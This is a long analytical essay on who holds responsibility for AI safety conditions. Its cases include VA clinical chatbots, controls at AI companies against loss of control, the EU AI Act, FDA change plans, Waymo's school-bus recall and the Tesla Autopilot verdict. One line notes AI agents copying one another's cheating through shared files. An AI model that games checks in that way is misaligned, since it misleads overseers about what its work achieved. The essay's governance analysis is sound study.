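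Evidence from the same department supports this. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, covers VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general-purpose chatbots that staff are allowed to use with patients' information. Staff had shared 135 prompts, or instructions for the chatbots, through an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes about patients, and the VA did not centrally check the output from them.

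The VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text, which can end up in a patient's record. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of those inventions could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

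The department had classed a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. This federal category covers AI that can significantly affect matters such as health and safety. The scribe listens to appointments and drafts notes, and its classification required testing before use, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. The chatbots could also draft notes, but they were not classed as high-impact, so they came with none of these requirements. Clinicians were responsible for checking the output of both products, but the department had also accepted duties of its own for the scribe.

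Incident reports could not supply the missing information. The inspectors searched the VA's reporting system for medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mentions of AI. But the system had no category for AI, and staff had no reliable way to tell which records a chatbot had helped to write. The search therefore cannot show whether AI caused no problems or caused problems that nobody recorded.

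Adding a category will help only if people use it. Dobbe notes that staff avoid reporting systems that are hard to use, produce no visible response, or might get them or a colleague into trouble. Clinicians have an obvious reason not to report a chatbot's mistake if they must admit they missed it.

The inspectors did not report that the chatbots had harmed anyone. In a first memo that January, VA OIG (2026) had warned that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The service then gave its patient safety centre a place on a committee that assesses AI and began work on adding AI to the reporting system. It aims to finish its response to the full review, including rules for clinical use, by April 2027. Meanwhile, Copilot Chat has gained web search, which neither chatbot had when the inspectors examined them, so anyone who had tested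 it without web search would need to test it again.

### AI companies' controls without a named owner

An AI company that uses its own model is both provider and deployer, so one team hands conditions to another. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* looked for the people who receive those conditions. It described a generic AI company, using the relevant laws and public documents that included the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and drew the system boundary around that company. For each control, the paper examined who carries it out and what feedback that person gets, and recorded a gap wherever the documents lacked this information.

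The documents describe technical controls in some detail but often leave out who manages them. Four tasks had no named person or team:

- keeping the policy on access to sensitive systems up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model;
- reporting incidents.

The documents describe mechanisms that enforce some policies, such as sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach. They do not specify who writes the policies or reviews them as a whole. Suppose a company grants an agent one small exception each week, and a reviewer correctly judges each to be harmless on its own. After a year the agent has 52 exceptions, and perhaps nobody has checked whether it is still safe with all of them.

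As noted earlier, the documents also name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit but nobody who can reduce it. If this reflects practice, employees who notice a problem might spend hours finding out who is allowed to act. But the executive who can approve wider use also has authority over scaling decisions, which may well include scaling back.

The analysts stress that a procedure missing from public documents may still exist in practice. A company may have good reasons not to publish its internal procedures, and the generic company combines several real ones, so the gaps reveal little about any particular firm, but they do show what outsiders cannot check. A company could close most of them by publishing a job title for each task, without revealing how its security works.

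### The moral crumple zone

Critics fear that handovers make it easy for companies to blame the people at the bottom, like the nurse in Kroll and colleagues' example who has to catch a chatbot's mistakes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

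One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and a misleading reading made operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, but chose to keep the reactor running. News reports still focused on human error.

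The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how a formal handover can assign blame in advance. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. The rules therefore assume that the pilot can take over, and if the pilot cannot, only the pilot appears to have failed.

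Elish writes about whom the public blames and does not try to settle who was legally liable. She also accepts that operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer got most of the blame, partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents.

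Her argument gives designers a strong reason not to hand over a condition and then take no further responsibility for it. It does not show that designers should keep every condition, because a software company cannot staff a hospital. Whether to hand over a condition depends on whether the person or organisation receiving it can act on it.

### Authority, information and resources

To meet a condition, a recipient needs the authority to act, the information to know when to act, and enough time, people and money to do it. Authority and information overlap with Dobbe's conditions for control. Resources deserve separate attention because a person can know what to do and still lack the time to do it.

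| Recipient and task | Authority | Information | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The VA's health IT team: keep the rules working | Partial, as it cannot edit the vendor's rules | Poor, with late notices, short-lived logs and voluntary reports | Three or four people |
| VA clinicians: check what a chatbot writes | Yes, they can correct or discard it | Partial, as they can check the patient's record but do not know the error rate for their prompts | Unknown |
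| Nurse on the fictional ward: reach the baby in time | Yes | Poor, as about 1% of alerts are true and the screen does not show a rising score | No second nurse at night |

The VA's IT team falls short on all three, so telling it to take more care would be pointless. The vendor would have to send better notices and the administrators provide more staff. Both were outside the focus of the analysis, which could show that the team needed help but provided less guidance on how to get it.

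Under this test, some people who work with a machine are still responsible. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking down. She had the authority to brake and could have seen the road, so her inattention mattered, and US accident investigators named it as the probable cause. But Elish notes that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's own emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. Dobbe adds that the investigators also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. People find it hard to stay alert when a machine does nearly all the work, and Uber had the means to make the driver's attention less critical.

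A manager can also pass the test on paper but not in practice. For example, a hospital's rules may allow a nurse to call for help at night when nobody is available to respond. The people receiving a condition should therefore help judge whether they can meet it, and the hospital should check that judgement against what happens, for instance by counting how often help arrived within 30 minutes.

If the recipient lacks what it needs to meet a condition, somebody else has to supply it or take the condition back. On the ward, managers could pay for a second nurse, or the designers could make the screen show when a score is rising. If neither is enough, the hospital should not use the alert in that way. A large health system may be able to insist on changes before it buys a product, but a small clinic that has to accept the supplier's standard terms may only be able to turn the product down.

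## Conditions handed to regulators and courts

A clinic that turns down an unsafe product protects its own patients, but the supplier can still sell it to other clinics. Only a public authority can stop that, because its decisions bind companies whether or not they agree. Similarly, local government can keep homes away from a chemical plant by refusing permission to everybody who wants to build there.

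| Power | Example | Why a designer or deployer cannot do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict where a system operates | Keep driverless cars off some roads at some hours | A company can restrict only its own cars |
| Require approval | Keep an untested medical device off the market | A hospital can refuse only for itself |
| Compel reports | Demand video of every incident of one kind | Suppliers and rivals can decline to share |
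| Order a recall | Make a manufacturer repair every unit it sold | A customer can ask for a repair only of its own unit |
| Assign liability | Make a company compensate an injured stranger | The stranger has no contract with the company |

Courts mostly hold the last power and regulators the others. All of them depend on information, and the companies have most of it.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

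The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the amended text. The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medical devices, hiring, education and policing.

A provider has to identify the risks of using such a system for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Foreseeable misuse is any other use that might result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a provider has to consider drivers who stop watching the road, even if the manual forbids it.

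Article 9(3) comes close to writing Leveson's boundary rule into law. It limits the provider's risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. Leveson has designers assume the worst about everything else, while the Act has providers consider the training and knowledge they can expect deployers to have. Under the Act, the supplier of an infection alert could therefore assume that the ward is ordinarily staffed.

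The Act then gives deployers duties of their own:

| Condition | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable risks | Reduce them by design first, then by safeguards, then by information and training | Follow the instructions for use |
| Human oversight | Build oversight measures in, or specify them for the deployer | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
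| Data | Train and test on suitable data | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Records | Make the system log events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems in use | Collect experience from users and correct faults | Monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if following the instructions may be unsafe |

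The deployer's duty on oversight is close to the test of authority, information and resources. A regulator could argue that a nurse working alone at night lacks the necessary support. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it sets no staffing level. It is more definite about records, which deployers must keep for six months, about six times as long as the VA keeps its detailed logs.

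The Act also covers the feedback loop in Dobbe's policing example. Providers have to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as patrols influence arrest records.

People who use AI privately are not deployers under the Act. If a parent asks a chatbot about a sick child, no organisation has a duty to assign a trained person to oversee the system or to keep logs. Any protection the parent gets has to come from the provider.

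### When a deployer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital might buy a general-purpose chatbot and configure it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The hospital would then take on the provider's duties for that system, because emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list.

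This is partly fair, because the hospital chose the use and the chatbot's maker may never have imagined it. But the hospital cannot retrain the model, so the Act requires the original provider to cooperate and supply information and technical access. That duty does not apply if the provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms, and a hospital that goes ahead anyway has duties it may be unable to fulfil. A sensible hospital would find a supplier that will help, or not use a chatbot for triage.

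A provider's description of its product can also affect whether the Act treats the product as high-risk. Under the amended definition, AI in a regulated product is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. Because of the second test, a company can't avoid the high-risk classification just by calling a safety feature a convenience. But that test refers to failures, and components can cause a loss while working as specified, as the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software did. A convenience feature that causes harm only by interacting with something else might therefore fall outside both tests, depending on how courts read "malfunction".

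### The dates in force

As of December 2026, most of these high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. Cooley, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The first date is 16 months later than planned and the second is 12 months later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, says that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than expected. Product models lawfully on sale by the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until their design changes significantly.

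The amendments also softened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

Other parts of the Act do apply, including duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban assigns responsibility according to what each party controls. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. How much a provider can reasonably be expected to correct depends partly on how it released the system, because a company that runs its model on its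 own website can still change it, while one that has published the model for download has much less control over the copies.

### Medical AI that changes after approval

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including diagnostic software, before companies can sell them. A company normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits devices that rarely change better than models that developers retrain every few months.

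In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, gives them three parts:

1. a description of the changes the company expects to make;
2. the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The company can then make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan. Similarly, the EU does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned it in its original assessment.

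On the fictional neonatal ward, a plan could let the supplier adjust the alert's thresholds for older babies after specified tests. But if the hospital added beds to the ward, false alerts would rise, and the FDA's rules on modifications would not apply because nobody would have changed the device. Device regulators have more control over the software version than over the ward where it is used.

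Utah has tried a different approach, approving a system for a narrow use and loosening supervision in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician has to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions after they are made. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

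These numbers cannot rule out rare mistakes. If reviewers find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). If they find none in 500, it could still be about 0.6%. The short list makes this risk easier to accept, because a poor choice of skin cream will usually do limited harm, but the same stages would be far too loose for insulin.

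The kind of review matters as much as the number of reviews. Requiring approval in advance can stop a bad prescription, but a later review may find it only after the patient has started treatment. Utah's authorities are accepting more risk to each patient as evidence accumulates, and they keep that risk small by limiting the treatments.

### Waymo and the school buses

Driverless cars show what a regulator can do once a product is in use. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but then drove on too early.

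Waymo's explanation appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which relied on predictions of other road users' behaviour. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars made those predictions. The software then sometimes classified a stationary Waymo as blocking the school bus, so the car moved on to get out of its way. The feature had not caused this problem before the change.

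| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new software across much of its fleet |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 3 December 2025 | NHTSA sends Waymo a compulsory list of questions |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
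| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo owned all the cars and had finished updating them three weeks before the recall, so the recall did not prompt the repair. It did create a public record of the cause and commit Waymo to a claim the regulator could check. Waymo reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

NHTSA opened its investigation with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which lists one incident, from a news report in Atlanta. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the investigators judged that there had probably been others. By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents.

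NHTSA's compulsory *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) went much further, demanding video of each incident, Waymo's analysis of the causes, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA also defined the system to include hardware, software and data "on or off the vehicle", and asked about the role of remote assistance. This boundary was wider than the recall's, which covered the driving software.

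An incident soon showed the value of the wider boundary. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how, on 12 January, a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

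The software fix addressed cars that moved on to avoid blocking a bus. It could not prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer, which led to the same hazard. An analyst who had included remote assistance in the analysis from the start would have had to consider what happens when a worker is wrong. Waymo could, for example, require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. But a single incident cannot explain the others, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

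The latest query covers 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but a car can be cited only if police or a camera catch it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

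### Who could have kept the cars away from the buses

| Condition | Waymo | School district | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a car does at a stopped bus | Controlled | Outside, though the district can record and report incidents | Influenced, through investigations and recalls |
| What a remote worker answers | Influenced, through training, staffing and the design of the question | Outside | Influenced, by asking how Waymo manages the work |
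| Whether the cars drive near schools at pick-up and drop-off times | Controlled | Influenced, by asking Waymo to stay away | Influenced by NHTSA; state law can restrict it |
| Where buses stop and which cameras they carry | Outside | Controlled | Influenced, through rules for school buses |
| Whether human drivers pass a stopped bus | Outside | Influenced, through cameras and tickets | Influenced, through traffic law |

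The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children usually get on and off buses. The district had no power to require this, and Texas law also keeps cities from regulating driverless cars. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had stopped or planned to. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo declined such requests.

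Waymo has accepted limits like this elsewhere, protecting people from hazards before it had a finished software remedy. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water, it tightened its weather restrictions as an interim remedy, as NHTSA recorded in the spring of 2026. When its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, the company restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's recall file.

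A reasonable argument against doing the same near schools is that children might be no safer if riders who could not get a Waymo went by ordinary car instead. A Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January.

On the other hand, a limit on driving near schools would also cover dangers unrelated to buses. On 23 January, a Waymo struck a child within two blocks of a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. According to NHTSA's summary, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. A human driver might well have hit the child too, so this incident alone is not enough to tell whether the limit would help.

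### The demand about fire engines and ambulances

In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation urged developers of driverless cars to keep them from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the department warned that a driverless car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

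No new rule backed this demand. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA planned to meet developers about the problem. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive stranded cars away. A fire service cannot redesign a car that blocks the road, although it can train its crews to deal with the blockage.

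NHTSA also plans to require driverless cars to show certain "behavioral competencies" in tests, and aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to be certain whether its vehicle complies. That is a good aim for conditions that a single car can meet, such as pulling over for a siren. To cover a fleet-wide problem like the backlog in San Francisco's power cut, the regulator would also have to test the fleet and its remote assistance together, for example by simulating a blackout and measuring how long the cars wait for answers.

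### A jury divides the blame

Courts usually become involved after a loss. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and struck a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

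In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that McGee was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company's bill came to:

> 33% × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may not be final.

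Tesla had argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the cruise control. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. As in the Williston crash, an inattentive driver and a permissive design both contributed. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but also held Tesla responsible, so he did not become a moral crumple zone who absorbed the company's share.

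The percentages divide blame, but control does not divide in the same way. McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road. Tesla might also have prevented it by disabling Autopilot on that road, since McGee might then not have reached for his phone. In safety engineering, each party that can prevent a loss should try to do so on the assumption that the other will fail. An engineer who used the verdict as a guide to design might miss this and conclude that Tesla had to address only a third of the problem.

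A verdict like this can make companies more careful, but the jury reached it more than six years after the crash and awarded money without ordering any change to the car. Courts also hear only the cases that somebody brings, and a family whose baby received antibiotics two hours late may never learn that an alert had sounded.

### Conditions without an owner

Some conditions can't be detected by any of the organisations that might act on them. Suppose 200 hospitals each have a ward like the fictional one, with a sepsis case every ten days, and the alert misses 10% of cases, or about 3.7 a year in each ward. If an update makes the alert miss one more case a year in every ward, a hospital that counts five missed cases instead of four will probably attribute the difference to chance. But across all 200 hospitals, missed cases rise from about 730 to 930 a year, and chance would rarely change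 the total by more than about 55.

The supplier could detect this if the hospitals reported their missed cases to it, and a regulator could require them to. For a single product, then, an owner is at least available. It is much harder to find one when the harm comes from several products together:

- Driverless taxis from several companies could stall in the same power cut. Each company can plan for its own fleet, but none controls the total number of cars in the street.
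- Infection alerts from different suppliers could each add a little to antibiotic use, and the resistant bacteria would spread between hospitals that had all kept within their own limits.
- AI agents from different companies could copy one another's cheating through shared files, as agents running one model did in Vaid's experiments.

The AI Act covers part of this. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but each only for its own model. Article 9(3) likewise leaves out any risk that the provider of a high-risk system cannot reasonably reduce, and a deployer's duties concern its own use. A harm that arises only from the combination can therefore occur even if everyone meets these duties.

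Someone with authority over the whole area would have to take responsibility for such conditions. For example, a city's transport department could set a combined limit on stalled cars across all fleets, if state law allowed it. The department would need to count the stalled cars and be able to act on the count, but it would not need to understand how the models work.

### Stronger duties, or fewer

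The case for placing more duties on providers is that they can correct a fault for everybody at once. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, which no school district or passenger could have done. Providers also have the records that show what went wrong. Where the user is a private individual, there may be no deployer to share the duties.

Opponents object that regulators know too little to write good rules. Waymo's case gives them some support, since NHTSA sent its compulsory questions 16 days after the company had finished its fix, and did not open its query into whether the fix worked until almost a year later. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, calls this kind of problem a "learning lag", in which activity outruns the capacity to analyse and learn from it. He drew the term from a study of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, then used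 it to examine health care AI through interviews with 35 people, 17 of them regulators or standard-setters. A lag is a good reason to be wary of detailed design rules, which may be out of date by the time they take effect, but not to drop reporting duties, because without them the regulator would learn even later.

Rules can also keep useful systems from people who would benefit. NHTSA is removing requirements written for human drivers, such as a brake pedal in a car that nobody will drive, and it is hard to see how this makes anyone less safe. The EU's legislators concluded that their timetable had burdened companies more than they expected. Delaying an AI system that is safer than what it replaces also causes harm, though nobody will sue over the accidents it would have prevented.

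Whether a system is safer depends on rates that the public often cannot see. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally pass one in 1,000 stopped school buses and human drivers pass one in 200. Keeping Waymo's cars away would then put children at greater risk if people drove themselves instead. If the rates were reversed, keeping the cars away would make children safer. NHTSA asked Waymo how many buses its cars had encountered, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses. Publishing both rates would do more to settle the dispute than another count of citations.

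Until then, a temporary limit on operation has an advantage over most other rules because the regulator needs to know so little to impose it. NHTSA would not have to find out why cars pass buses before pressing Waymo to keep away from them at certain hours. Waymo, which has the data, could end the limit by showing that the cars now stop and stay stopped. Riders near schools would have worse service for a few hours a day, a modest drawback if the evidence takes months and a larger one if nobody sets a date for reviewing the limit.
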